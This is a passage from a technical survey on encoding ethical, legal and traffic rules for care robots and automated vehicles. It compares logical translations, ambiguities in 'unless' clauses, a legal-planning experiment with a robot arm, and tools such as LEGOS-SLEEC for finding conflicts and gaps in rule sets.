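Under the translation, the robot also reads its measures immediately after the trigger. This causes difficulties for R3 because when the robot finds the user on the floor, it has not yet asked whether she wants help, so humanAssents needs a starting value. If that value is "false", the rule forbids a call for four minutes, even if she says "yes" ten seconds later. If it is "true", the rule requires a call within four minutes, even if she then says "no". The designers could avoid both results by using her answer, instead of the fall, as the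 trigger for a rule about consent.

Another translation gives some of the same rules a different meaning. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate SLEEC rules into a form of first-order logic, in which each state in a trace has a time, a set of events and a value for every measure. They treat a missing deadline as a deadline of zero, so the response must happen at once, whereas in tock-CSP it can wait indefinitely. R1 sets no deadline for RemindLater, so when the user is occupied, the robot must postpone her reminder immediately under the first-order translation but might never do so under the tock-CSP one.

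How a missing deadline is interpreted can change which rule is redundant. In an example from Getir Yaman and colleagues, two rules require a firefighting drone to sound an alarm when it starts filming near a person, but only the second sets a deadline, of two seconds. They find the first rule redundant because it is weaker. If a missing deadline meant "at once", the first rule would be stricter and the second would be redundant.

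The tock-CSP translation is also stricter about other events. While a rule monitors a response, it blocks the other events it mentions. For example, if the user is not occupied at mealtime, R1 prevents the robot from issuing RemindLater until it has told her about the meal. The first-order translation restricts only the event named in the current response.

### Translation into classical logic

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* that rules of this kind don't need a special logic. They translate the rules into classical propositional logic, which has only true-or-false statements and connectives such as "and", "or" and "not".

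Troquard and colleagues start by defining "φ unless ψ" as "if not ψ, then φ", following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" therefore implies only that Ana attends if she is not in Rome. It doesn't imply that she misses the meeting if she is in Rome, because a speaker could add, without contradiction, that she may still attend remotely. The words "in which case χ" add a second condition, "if ψ, then χ".

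A rule with several exceptions then becomes a list of separate conditions. For the curtain rule, let a stand for "she asks", d for "she is dressed" and h for "she is highly distressed". The robot's possible obligations are o (open the curtains), n (do not open them) and s (say why not). The translation is:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

The robot's sensors supply the values of a, d and h, and standard software works out which obligations follow. The logic has no obligation operator, because o, n and s are ordinary statements that describe obligations. This keeps the logic simple, but it also treats o and n as unrelated. If two rules produced both, the software would accept them unless someone had added a formula stating that they exclude each other.

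Troquard and colleagues also show that the translated formula grows at most with the square of the rule's length. Deciding whether a set of rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is true even if every condition and response is a single statement or its negation. They prove it by encoding 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, in rules of this simple form. If all the conditions are negated statements and all the responses are unnegated ones, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the rules.

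A care robot is unlikely to encounter the worst case. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a robot to have tens of rules at most. In the hard cases, some facts are also unknown, and the same statements are responses in some rules and conditions in others. If the sensors have established whether each condition holds and no response is itself a condition, the robot only has to look up which branch of each rule applies.

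### The curtain rule in four situations

When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, she may or may not be undressed, and she may or may not be highly distressed. The translation by Troquard and colleagues gives these results:

| Undressed? | Highly distressed? | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Open the curtains |
| Yes | No | Leave them closed and explain why |
| Yes | Yes | Open the curtains |
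| No | Yes | Open the curtains |

In the last case, she is distressed but dressed, so the condition for the second exception holds but the condition for the first does not. The formula requires the robot to open the curtains because she is dressed, regardless of her distress.

Getir Yaman and colleagues give a version of this rule with time limits. The robot must open the curtains within 60 seconds of a request, unless the user is underdressed, in which case it must refuse within 30 seconds. If her distress is above "medium", it must open them within 60 seconds. The four results are the same, but the first exception only requires a refusal and doesn't forbid opening the curtains. In tock-CSP, the rule blocks the opening only until the robot has refused. It then returns to waiting for a request and allows the curtains to open, so a robot could refuse, open them a second later and still comply.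 Adding "not CurtainsOpened" with a suitable time limit, perhaps in a second rule, would prevent this.

### Two readings of a second "unless"

The curtain rule conceals a disagreement about what a chain of "unless" clauses means. On one reading, each exception is an exception to the one before it:

open, unless undressed, in which case (refuse, unless distressed, in which case open)

On the other reading, each exception applies to everything before it:

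(open, unless undressed, in which case refuse), unless distressed, in which case open

The readings can give different responses when the second exception's condition holds but the first one's does not. On the nested reading, the robot never checks the second exception and gives its original response. On the other reading, the last exception whose condition holds determines the response. For the curtain rule, the robot opens the curtains on both readings. If the last clause told the robot to call a carer instead, it would open the curtains for a dressed but distressed user on the nested reading and call a carer on the other.

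Troquard and colleagues choose the nested reading, and note in a footnote that the other bracketing would allow a similar analysis. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* follows them. Getir Yaman and colleagues choose the other reading, and their translation tests the last "unless" first. Feng, Townsend and colleagues state the same convention explicitly, treating "A unless B unless C" as "(A unless B) unless C". Calinescu and colleagues also let the outermost true condition decide.

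The if–then–else version of the rule in Assadi and Inverardi's *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* gives the same results as the nested reading, because the robot considers the user's distress only if she is undressed. However, the paper's general template starts with "if c0 then a0", where c0 is the original rule's trigger. If a programmer used the user's request as c0, the first branch would apply to every request, and the robot would open the curtains whether or not she was dressed. The paper's worked example avoids this by using "the user is dressed" as the first condition.

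The choice of reading matters more for other published rules:

| Rule | Situation | Nested reading | Last true exception decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone: when filming starts, sound an alarm, unless a person is nearby (go home), unless it is above 35°C (no response) | Nobody nearby, 40°C | Sound the alarm | No response required |
| Rehabilitation robot's exercise rule | Patient is hurt and stopped early, but the robot has not encouraged her | Encourage her | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |
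| Rehabilitation robot's exercise rule | Patient is unhurt and has finished her repetitions, and the robot encouraged her earlier | Show the next exercise | Ask how she is and what she would prefer |

Neither reading suits the whole exercise rule. The second gets help to an injured patient sooner, but it interrupts a patient who has done everything right. The readings always agree if a later condition holds only when the earlier ones do. For instance, the dressing robot has to finish within 90 seconds if the room is below 19°C and within 60 seconds if it is below 17°C, and a room below 17°C is also below 19°C.

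Designers can remove the ambiguity in the SLEEC language by using curly brackets to show which response each exception applies to. They can also spell out the full condition for each response, as the translation into classical logic does. If they do neither, an auditor has to know which tool they used, because the same text and log could lead to opposite findings depending on the tool.

### What each language can express

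An "otherwise" clause specifies a fallback for a robot that misses a deadline. Under the definitions by Feng, Townsend and colleagues, a robot that carries out the fallback on time has complied with the rule. A robot that never examined patients within 30 minutes, but always visited them within the next five, would therefore have a perfect compliance record. If the first deadline matters in itself, the auditor has to count how often the robot used the fallback.

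The grammar allows "otherwise" only after a required event, not after a prohibition. For the robot that disclosed health details, a designer would need a second rule, triggered by the disclosure, that requires the robot to tell the user. This doesn't produce Chisholm's contradiction, because the second rule applies only to traces that contain a disclosure. If the robot discloses the details and then tells the user, the trace breaks the first rule and complies with the second.

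| Language | Time | Exceptions | Priorities | Permissions | Repair after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | No | Only if written into each condition | No; conflicting duties are a contradiction | Yes, as the absence of a prohibition | Poor; formulas become contradictory or redundant |
| Dyadic deontic logic | Not in the basic form | Yes, as duties under narrower conditions | Through the ranking of worlds | Yes, including conditional ones | Yes |
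| Defeasible deontic logic | Not in the basic form | Yes | Yes, between any two rules | Yes, both weak and strong | In versions that list fallback duties in order |
| SLEEC language (Getir Yaman and colleagues) | Deadlines and time-limited prohibitions | Yes, with "unless" | Only within a rule, by the order of its clauses | Only by leaving an action unrestricted | "Otherwise" after a missed deadline; a separate rule after a forbidden act |
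| SLEEC variant with scopes and "after" | Deadlines, delays and periods when a rule applies | Yes, with "unless" | Only within a rule, by the order of its clauses | Only by leaving an action unrestricted | "Otherwise" after a missed deadline |
| Classical logic (Troquard and colleagues) | No | Yes, as separate conditions | Only within a rule, by the order of its clauses | Only by leaving an action unrestricted | Only if designers add a statement that a violation has occurred |

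## Putting laws into a form a robot can apply

The designers of the ALMI robot could reword their rule about falls when they found a flaw in it. A team that encodes a statute has less freedom, because a legislature sets the text and courts ultimately decide what it means. The team has to work out what the law already requires, often from several documents, and state it precisely enough for a machine to apply.

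### Legal sources and open terms

In Germany, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, sets general guidelines for traffic. The German Road Traffic Regulation makes them more specific, and court rulings settle what particular phrases mean. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) examines the rules for dual carriageways and finds that neither the Convention nor the Regulation defines overtaking. An earlier formalisation had assumed that a driver overtakes by changing lane, passing and moving back, but German courts count passing alone as overtaking.

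The Regulation also allows a driver to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle. A court set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used the truck figure.

Rules in the same text can also contradict each other. Traffic on a motorway's main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let vehicles merge one at a time. The Regulation doesn't make either rule an exception to the other, and the drivers often share the blame for an accident during such a merge. An engineer who needs one answer could use a "rulebook", which ranks rules so that a vehicle breaks the less important one when it cannot keep both. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) gives the example of ranking collision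 avoidance above staying centred in a lane. Few people would dispute that ranking, but an engineer who ranked the two motorway rules would be settling a question that the Regulation leaves open.

Many legal terms have no exact boundary. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the open texture of law. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are deliberately vague to leave room for context and changing social norms. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues argue instead that traffic rules are imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence. They think precise rules make sense for automated vehicles because these vehicles record the traffic around them.

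The choice between these explanations affects how much a robot's sensors can help. For example, the care robot has a legal duty to collect only the minimum personal information. Its records can show exactly which images it kept, but more evidence would not settle whether it needed each one, because that calls for a judgement about the purpose of the images.

### Legal rules in a robot's planner

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, built a system that checks a robot's actions against legal rules before the robot carries them out. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. They wrote the rules themselves, by analogy with real laws, so the experiment tests the checking system but not how well it interprets an actual statute.

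The main rule bars the cube from the centre cell. When a sign turns yellow, the cube must first visit a yellow cell, much as a person scans a key card at a checkpoint. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the cube may enter the centre. If not, the sign turns red and the robot must stop.

The system makes each decision in five steps:

1. A world model, which is a neural network that predicts the effects of actions, takes a camera image and the arm's position and predicts the result of a possible push.
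2. Small trained components called probes turn the model's internal representation into facts, such as "the cube is in the centre cell" or "the sign is yellow".
3. A program applies the rules to these facts using defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another, and derives what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.
4. The planner builds a tree of possible plans, each up to three pushes long, and discards any push that it predicts will put the cube in a forbidden position.
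5. The robot carries out the first push of the chosen plan and then plans again.

The rules also cover violations and conflicts. If the cube is in the centre illegally, a fallback duty requires it to leave, and the planner makes the nearest legal cell its new goal. The example includes a red sign to create a conflict. When the sign is present, one rule requires the cube to be in the centre while the main rule requires it to stay out. Each duty implies a permission in this logic, so the cube may both enter the centre and stay out, and under a further rule the robot must not move in that case. Stopping is harmless for an arm pushing a cube, but a care robot that stopped in a doorway during a fire could block the user's way out.

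Waldner and colleagues compared three types of agent. The "realistic" agent ignores the law, and the "social" agent discards illegal pushes. The "deviant" agent counts each violation as a loss of half a cell of progress, so it crosses the centre when the shortcut gains more than that. Each agent did 50 variations of each of eight tasks, or 400 runs.

The social agent kept the whole cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. It reached its goal in 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the realistic agent, because a violation turned the sign red and stopped the agent. It also responded to the sign, taking 7.4% of its chances to enter the centre while entry was forbidden and 53.5% while the sign was green.

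Most of the social agent's violations came from errors in predicting or reading the cube's position. An otherwise identical agent that received the true position from the simulator complied in 93% of runs. The average error was 3.1 centimetres, but the largest 1% of errors were at least 19 centimetres, more than the width of a cell. The fallback duty to leave the centre applied to the social agent 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. Compliance rose to 88.7% when the planner added a 4-centimetre margin around the cube.

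A second experiment added a rule while the robot was working. At the third time step, the sign changed to white and the robot was given a new duty to return the cube to its starting cell whenever the sign is white. The cube was in the centre at that point in 152 of the 400 runs. In 112 of these, it had been allowed there until the sign changed. Following the fallback duty, the robot moved the cube out of the centre by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. The cube returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs.

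The system can therefore take on a new rule without retraining. But the 112 cubes that had entered legally were in violation as soon as the sign changed, before the robot could respond. An auditor would need to know when each rule came into force to tell these cases from real disobedience. The system's log would help, since it records the rule, facts and verdict for every decision. The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while the planner took 12.5 seconds per action.

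### One prohibition, four physical constraints

A legal conclusion such as "the cube must not be in the centre cell" doesn't specify exactly which movements a planner must rule out. The prohibition could apply to the cube's midpoint or its whole area, and along the cube's entire path or only where it comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues call this the ontological isomorphism gap, meaning that one legal conclusion has many faithful translations into physical constraints. They measured the gap for this one rule by scoring the same runs in four ways.

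| What must stay out of the centre | Social | Deviant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any part of the cube, along the whole path | 65.5% | 44.8% | 11.3% |
| Any part of the cube, at rest | 83.3% | 49.7% | 13.0% |
| The cube's midpoint, along the whole path | 94.8% | 55.7% | 13.8% |
| The cube's midpoint, at rest | 97.8% | 68.0% | 35.2% |

The social agent's compliance ranges from 65.5% to 97.8%, although its behaviour is the same in every row. Under the most lenient definition, the deviant agent scores 68.0%, which is higher than the social agent's score under the strictest one. Two manufacturers could therefore publish compliance rates for the same law that can't be compared. The researchers did not rerun the experiment under each definition, so the table doesn't show how the robot would behave if it planned with a different one.

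They didn't notice how many definitions were possible until they built the grid and tried to enforce the rule, which a legislator would never do. A similar problem would arise if a law forbade a care robot to enter the user's bedroom without permission. The robot might stop with its wheels outside the door and reach in to hand her a glass of water, or stay in the corridor and point its camera through the open door. An engineer has to decide which of these counts as entering, and a lawyer concerned with privacy might care more about the camera than the wheels.

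### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Researchers have gone furthest with road traffic law. Many of them use temporal logics, which add operators such as "always" and "at some point" to ordinary logic. Maierhofer and colleagues formalised rules for German motorways in four steps:

1. They collected the relevant legislation, court decisions and legal commentary, and consulted lawyers.
2. They restated each rule as a precise sentence in ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it.
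3. They defined the terms in the sentence, such as "in the same lane", mathematically.
4. They combined these terms into a formula.

One of the rules concerns following distance. The German Regulation says that a driver behind another vehicle must, "as a rule", keep a sufficient distance to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly slows down or stops. Slightly simplified, the formal version is:

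G((other vehicle ahead in same lane ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] other vehicle began to cut in) ⇒ safe distance kept)

G means "at every moment", and O[0, 3 s] means "at some moment in the last three seconds". So if another vehicle cuts in, the driver has three seconds to restore the distance. The Regulation's phrase "as a rule" allows exceptions without listing them, but the formula allows only this one.

The safe distance d depends on both vehicles' speeds:

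d = v²/2a − w²/2b + v × t

Here v, a and t are the rear vehicle's speed, maximum braking rate and reaction time, and w and b are the front vehicle's speed and maximum braking rate. The first term is the rear vehicle's braking distance, the second is the front vehicle's, and the third is how far the rear vehicle travels before it starts braking. Maierhofer and colleagues set a to 10 m/s², b to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles are travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), the safe distance is 38.6 − 36.7 + 8.3, or about 10 metres.

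That is only about two car lengths, partly because it assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer better than a person. Esterle and colleagues assumed one second. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applied the same German provision to American data, using a three-second rule recommended in the United States. In *MakSafe* (2026), Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues check that a vehicle is always more than two seconds from a collision on its predicted course, a safety rule that does not come from a statute.

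| Version of the rule | Distance required when both vehicles travel at 100 km/h |
|---|---|
| Formula above, reaction time of 0.3 seconds | 10 metres |
| Formula above, reaction time of 1 second | 30 metres |
| Three-second rule | 83 metres |
| More than two seconds from a collision | Any distance |

The last rule allows any distance between vehicles travelling at the same speed, because they never meet. It assumes that the vehicle ahead keeps its current acceleration, while the German provision is about a vehicle that suddenly brakes. In the example from Labzhaniia and colleagues, a car travelling at 5 m/s can enter either of two lanes, each with another car 5.5 metres ahead. Entering the left lane complies, because the car there is also doing 5 m/s. Entering the right lane breaks the rule, because the car there is doing only 2 m/s and a collision would follow in less than two seconds. As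 in the cube experiment, the verdict holds only if a prediction is correct, in this case about how the other cars will behave.

### How often people break the formal rules

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Only 62.9% of the vehicles always kept the safe distance, even with the short reaction time. About 78% kept to the speed limit, and 36.6% followed every rule tested. Esterle and colleagues measured time instead of counting vehicles, and found that drivers were closer than the safe distance about 8% of the time in a German recording and about 4% in a Chinese one.

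A high rate of violations could mean that people drive dangerously or that the formula is stricter than the law, so these figures don't show how many drivers a court would convict. Esterle and colleagues used the recordings partly to find mistakes in their definitions, and suggest that a rate close to 100% would probably indicate an error in the formalisation.

The recordings can also be wrong. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) compared four driving datasets in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*. The share of road users recorded above 14 m/s, roughly an urban speed limit, ranged from under 1% to over 6%. But one dataset included speeds of almost 100 m/s, which the researchers attributed to noise.

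### Errors in translation

Translating a law into a formula can change what the law says. *ROMAN* (2026), a method for testing automated vehicles, uses a Chinese provision that lets drivers turn right at a red light if they do not impede other vehicles or pedestrians. In the formal version, which comes from an earlier project, a car at the junction with nobody in its way must exceed a certain speed within a set time. This turns a permission into an obligation, so a car that waited for the green light would violate the formula even though the law allows it to wait. Defeasible deontic logic can avoid this mistake because it has a separate operator for permission. *Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) uses this logic to encode an overtaking rule from Queensland, including its exceptions and vague terms.

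Writing formulas by hand is also slow, and someone has to revise them whenever the law changes. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules from German court decisions about solid white lines into the programming language Prolog. They told the model to identify who must do what, describe the road scene, write the code and explain it. It translated 15 of the rules correctly, compared with 12 when it worked from examples without these steps. When a rule mentioned a safe distance, the model tended to write a condition called "safe_distance" without giving a number. A better model could fix the other mistakes but not this one, because the text doesn't specify the distance.

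Software also has to identify which provisions apply in a given situation. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and used a language model to label each one with the road situations it covers. The model found 96% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels it gave were correct. For example, it often labelled a provision as applying to junctions just because the provision mentioned traffic lights. After the researchers trained it on a structured list of road situations, 76% of its labels were correct, and it still found 95% of the correct labels.

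Because of these problems, some developers combine language models with formal rules. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a language model to propose what a car should do, then checks the proposal against formal rules, including the German safe-distance provision. It keeps the rules out of the model's instructions because the model might interpret them ambiguously.

### The objection that encoding is interpretation

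Under the German Regulation, courts decide what distance is "sufficient". An engineer who sets it at 10 metres makes that decision for every car that runs the software, before any judge has heard a case.

In *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) argue that encoding a law always involves interpreting it. They encoded an Australian statute on financial products, and criticise the assumption that coders can simply follow the plain meaning of a text. They cite a study in which coders with similar legal training, working together, encoded the same legislation in significantly different ways. Another study found 48 possible readings of a two-sentence provision.

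Critics also worry about what happens after a law is encoded. COHUBICOL's *Computational legalism*, from a research project on law and computing, objects that software usually shapes people's behaviour without democratic debate or any legal process for interpreting and contesting it. A driver accused of following too closely, by contrast, can argue in court that the distance was sufficient. The legal scholar Hildebrandt adds that drafting a law in code could influence how people read the official text, even if the code has no legal force. For instance, if most cars kept 10 metres apart, a court might come to regard that distance as normal.

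The objection is right that engineers make legal choices, but they would make them even without writing formal rules. A car on a motorway has to keep some distance from the vehicle ahead. Jian and colleagues note that most automated vehicles learn to drive from data, without an explicit statement of the law. A car trained on the recordings described above would learn its following distance from drivers, more than a third of whom broke the formal rule. Its makers would still have made a legal choice, and a court would find it harder to identify and correct than a written rule.

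Linking each formal rule to its source can limit the problem. Maierhofer and colleagues list the legal provisions behind every formula and provide a plain-language version for lawyers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly proposes pairing code with the natural-language text, so that the code can refer to court decisions and other law that nobody has encoded. These links are useful only if lawyers check them. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff found that only two of nine earlier sets of formal traffic rules reflected court decisions and lawyers' feedback.

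Designers can also record which interpretation they chose. Waldner and colleagues recommend publishing every rule with the physical definition its drafters had in mind, such as "no part of the cube, at any point on its path". For the care robot's duty to collect only the minimum personal information, a record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Data-protection law: collect only the minimum personal information |
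| Open term | "Minimum" |
| Interpretation | Keep images for 24 hours after a fall; otherwise delete them at once |
| Reason | A doctor may need to see how the user fell |
| Decided by | The manufacturer's lawyer, after consulting users and nurses |
| Refer to a person | Any request to keep images for longer |

A recorded interpretation can still be wrong. But if a court later ruled that 24 hours was too long, the manufacturer would know which line to change, and an auditor could identify the robots that had used the old figure.

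A third response is to leave unclear cases to people. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports the view of Australian commentators that only prescriptive rules are easy to encode, and that a person should decide wherever a provision calls for judgement. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* sorts by area of law instead, and considers data protection and rules for operating machines suitable for encoding. But both areas contain open terms, such as "minimum" in data protection and "safe distance" in rules for operating machines, so designers would have to check each rule for them.

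For provisions that need judgement, *Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests that software could check whether a legal argument considers every required factor, even if it cannot decide how much each factor matters.

Referring a case to a person also takes time. A care robot can wait for an answer about keeping images, but a car at 100 km/h has no time to ask whether it is following too closely, so people have to interpret the rule in advance. A contributor to Law School Policy Review's blog symposium on "Rules as Code" (2025) argues that coders would have fewer missing details to fill in if legislators wrote laws with encoding in mind. A legislature could, for example, set a following distance for automated cars and keep the flexible standard for human drivers.

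## Finding conflicts and gaps in a set of rules

Lawyers, nurses, ethicists and engineers all contribute rules for a care robot, and a rule that looks sensible on its own can conflict with someone else's. Calinescu and colleagues therefore check the whole set for well-formedness issues before anyone builds it into the robot. These issues are faults in the rules rather than in the robot's behaviour.

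### Five kinds of fault

Feng and colleagues distinguish five issues:

| Issue | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always leads to a breach | The robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, but must not open them for 40 minutes after one |
| Situational conflict | Triggering the rule leads to a breach in some situations | The robot must report smoke while the user's refusal still bars it from calling |
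| Redundancy | Other rules already require everything this one does | The robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, but other rules make it signal at once and open them within 20 minutes of the signal |
| Insufficiency | The robot can follow every rule and still do something undesirable | The robot keeps the user's pictures confidential but films her all day |
| Over-restrictiveness | The robot cannot do part of its job without breaking a rule | The robot should stay with a fallen user for 30 minutes, but must call support within 10 minutes and leave within 15 minutes of the call |

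Situational conflicts are easier to miss than vacuous ones, because the rules are compatible most of the time. Whether a rule is redundant can depend on the exact times. If the robot had 40 minutes after its signal instead of 20, the 30-minute rule would no longer be redundant. A redundant rule does no harm while the robot runs, but someone may later edit one version of a duty and forget the other, which creates a conflict.

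Software can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. To find the other two issues, it also needs a description of what people want the robot to do or avoid. The design team therefore writes concerns, which describe behaviour that the rules should prevent, and facts, which describe functions that must remain possible. A rule applies only if its trigger occurs, whereas a concern or fact describes something that actually happens. In the last example in the table, the fact is that a user falls and the robot does not leave her within 30 minutes. The rules make the robot leave after 25 minutes at most, so no trace that follows them contains this fact.

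### Comparing two rules at a time

Getir Yaman and colleagues compare rules in pairs, using their translation into tock-CSP. They use FDR, a model checker, which is a program that explores every sequence of events a system allows. The method has four steps:

1. Select the pairs of rules that have at least one event in common. Other pairs cannot interfere with each other.
2. Combine the two processes so that a shared event can happen only when both rules allow it. An extra process gives both rules the same reading of each measure, such as the temperature.
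3. Search for a deadlock, where nothing more can happen and even time cannot pass, and for a timed deadlock, where time can pass but no event can happen. Either one counts as a conflict.
4. If the rules do not conflict, check whether one of them is redundant, meaning that adding it to the other excludes no sequence of events.

Two rules for a firefighting drone produce a deadlock. If the battery is critically low and the temperature is below 25°C, the drone must fly home within a minute. It must not fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. FDR found a trace in which the battery becomes critical, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and another 47 seconds pass. The drone must now fly home, but the alarm rule still forbids it.

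Another pair of rules produces a timed deadlock. When the battery is critical and a person is nearby, one rule requires the drone to fly home and the other requires it to sound its alarm. Neither sets a deadline. In tock-CSP, each rule blocks the event that the other requires, although a reader might expect the drone to do both. The first-order translation allows the drone to comply by doing both at once. An engineer who receives a conflict report therefore has to check whether the conflict comes from the rules themselves or from the translation.

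One version of the ALMI rule set has 39 rules, which make 741 pairs. Getir Yaman and colleagues still expect the method to be practical, because each check involves only two rules.

Comparing pairs can miss a redundancy that depends on three rules. In the curtain example, neither the rule about signalling nor the rule about opening the curtains after the signal makes the 30-minute rule redundant by itself. The method can also make a conflict look less serious than it is. Feng and colleagues give an abstract example that could apply to a care robot like this:

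- After a fall, call support within 5 minutes.
- After calling support, leave the user within 5 minutes.
- After a fall, do not leave the user for 10 minutes.

Checking the rules in pairs shows that the two rules about leaving can clash, but only checking all three rules together shows that these two clash after every fall.

### Checking the whole set at once

Feng and colleagues built a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC, which translates the whole set into first-order logic. For four of the issues, it asks whether a particular kind of trace exists:

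| Issue | Is there a trace that… | The issue is present if the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | follows every rule and contains this rule's trigger? | No |
| Redundancy | follows all the other rules but breaks this one? | No |
| Over-restrictiveness | follows every rule and contains the fact? | No |
| Insufficiency | follows every rule and contains the concern? | Yes |

Situational conflicts are harder to detect because the software must find a history after which every possible continuation breaks a rule. LEGOS-SLEEC simplifies the search by looking for a moment when a rule is triggered while other duties block its response. Every conflict it finds this way is real, but it can miss conflicts that develop without a blocked response. A clean result is therefore less reliable for situational conflicts than for the other issues.

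The tool also explains each problem. If no suitable trace exists, it uses the logical proof to highlight the clauses responsible. For an insufficiency, it shows a trace in which the robot follows every rule and the concern still occurs.

In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng and colleagues advise fixing conflicts first, because they can hide gaps. If a rule has a vacuous conflict, its trigger never occurs in any trace that follows the rules. A concern that begins with the same trigger then looks impossible, so the tool reports no gap. For the same reason, other rules with that trigger look redundant. Designers should therefore check for redundancy last, and repeat the checks after each repair.

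### A smoke alarm after a fall

ALMI's smoke rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of an alarm. The first version of its fall rule forbade calls for four minutes if the user did not assent. The four minutes, also used below, comes from Calinescu and colleagues' table of rules, but their discussion gives three.

| Smoke alarm | Call due by | When the robot may call, with a four-minute ban | When it may call, with a one-minute ban |
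|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds before the fall, with no call yet | 30 seconds after the fall | Never | Never |
| At the same time as the fall | 2 minutes | Never | From 1 to 2 minutes |
| 1 minute after | 3 minutes | Never | From 1 to 3 minutes |
| 2 minutes after | 4 minutes | Never, or only as the ban ends | From 2 to 4 minutes |
| 3 minutes after | 5 minutes | From 4 to 5 minutes | From 3 to 5 minutes |

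With a four-minute ban, the robot cannot follow both rules if the alarm goes off less than two minutes after the fall. If the alarm goes off at exactly two minutes, LEGOS-SLEEC finds a conflict because it counts the last instant of a ban as part of it, while the tock-CSP translation lets the robot call as the ban ends. Calinescu and colleagues say the clash occurs for alarms in the first three minutes, but an alarm at two and a half minutes leaves the robot half a minute to call.

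If the ban lasts B minutes and the smoke rule allows D minutes, the rules clash when the alarm goes off no later than B − D minutes after the fall. With B = 4 and D = 2, this limit is two minutes. Calinescu and colleagues cut the ban to one minute, which makes the limit −1, so an alarm after the fall never causes a clash. Even if the alarm and the fall happen together, the robot has a minute to call after the ban ends.

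The negative number also means that the repair is incomplete. If the alarm goes off 90 seconds before the fall and the robot has not yet called, it has 30 seconds left to call but must wait 60. A robot that reports smoke immediately would never have this conflict, but the smoke rule allows a delay. The designers could fix this by lifting the ban when the smoke alarm is already sounding at the time of the fall.

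They could not use the same exception to keep the four-minute ban. The robot reads its measures as soon as it detects the fall, so the exception would not apply to an alarm that started a minute later.

### An unconscious user

The fall rule's other fault is that it is over-restrictive when the user is unconscious. To detect this, the team could write the fact that an unresponsive user is on the floor and the robot calls within four minutes. Because she cannot assent, the first version of the rule forbids the call during those four minutes, so no trace that follows the rules contains this fact.

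| User | First version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive, assents | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responsive, does not assent | Do not call for 4 minutes | Do not call for 1 minute |
| Unresponsive | Do not call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

Calinescu and colleagues say that under the first version, no possible trace had the robot calling for help for an unresponsive user. Strictly, the robot could have called once the ban ended after four minutes, but no rule required it to. If the team had written the fact with a limit of ten minutes, the over-restrictiveness check would have found no problem. The team would also have needed a concern, such as an unresponsive user for whom the robot has not called after ten minutes. The rules allow this, so the tool would have reported an insufficiency.

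Someone also has to specify in LEGOS-SLEEC that an unresponsive person cannot assent, which people take for granted. The tool treats every event and measure as independent, so it would otherwise allow a trace in which the user is unresponsive and also assents. In that trace the robot must call, so the tool would report that the fact is possible and miss the fault.

### Nine sets of rules

Feng and colleagues evaluated LEGOS-SLEEC in 2024 on nine systems, including a forest-protection drone, the dressing robot and ALMI. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules, with 15 to 39 for each system. They reviewed the rules by hand before running the tool, which analysed each set in less than 50 seconds on a laptop.

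| Issue | Genuine | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

These figures add up to 68 genuine issues, although the paper's abstract gives 62 and its table of repairs covers 63.

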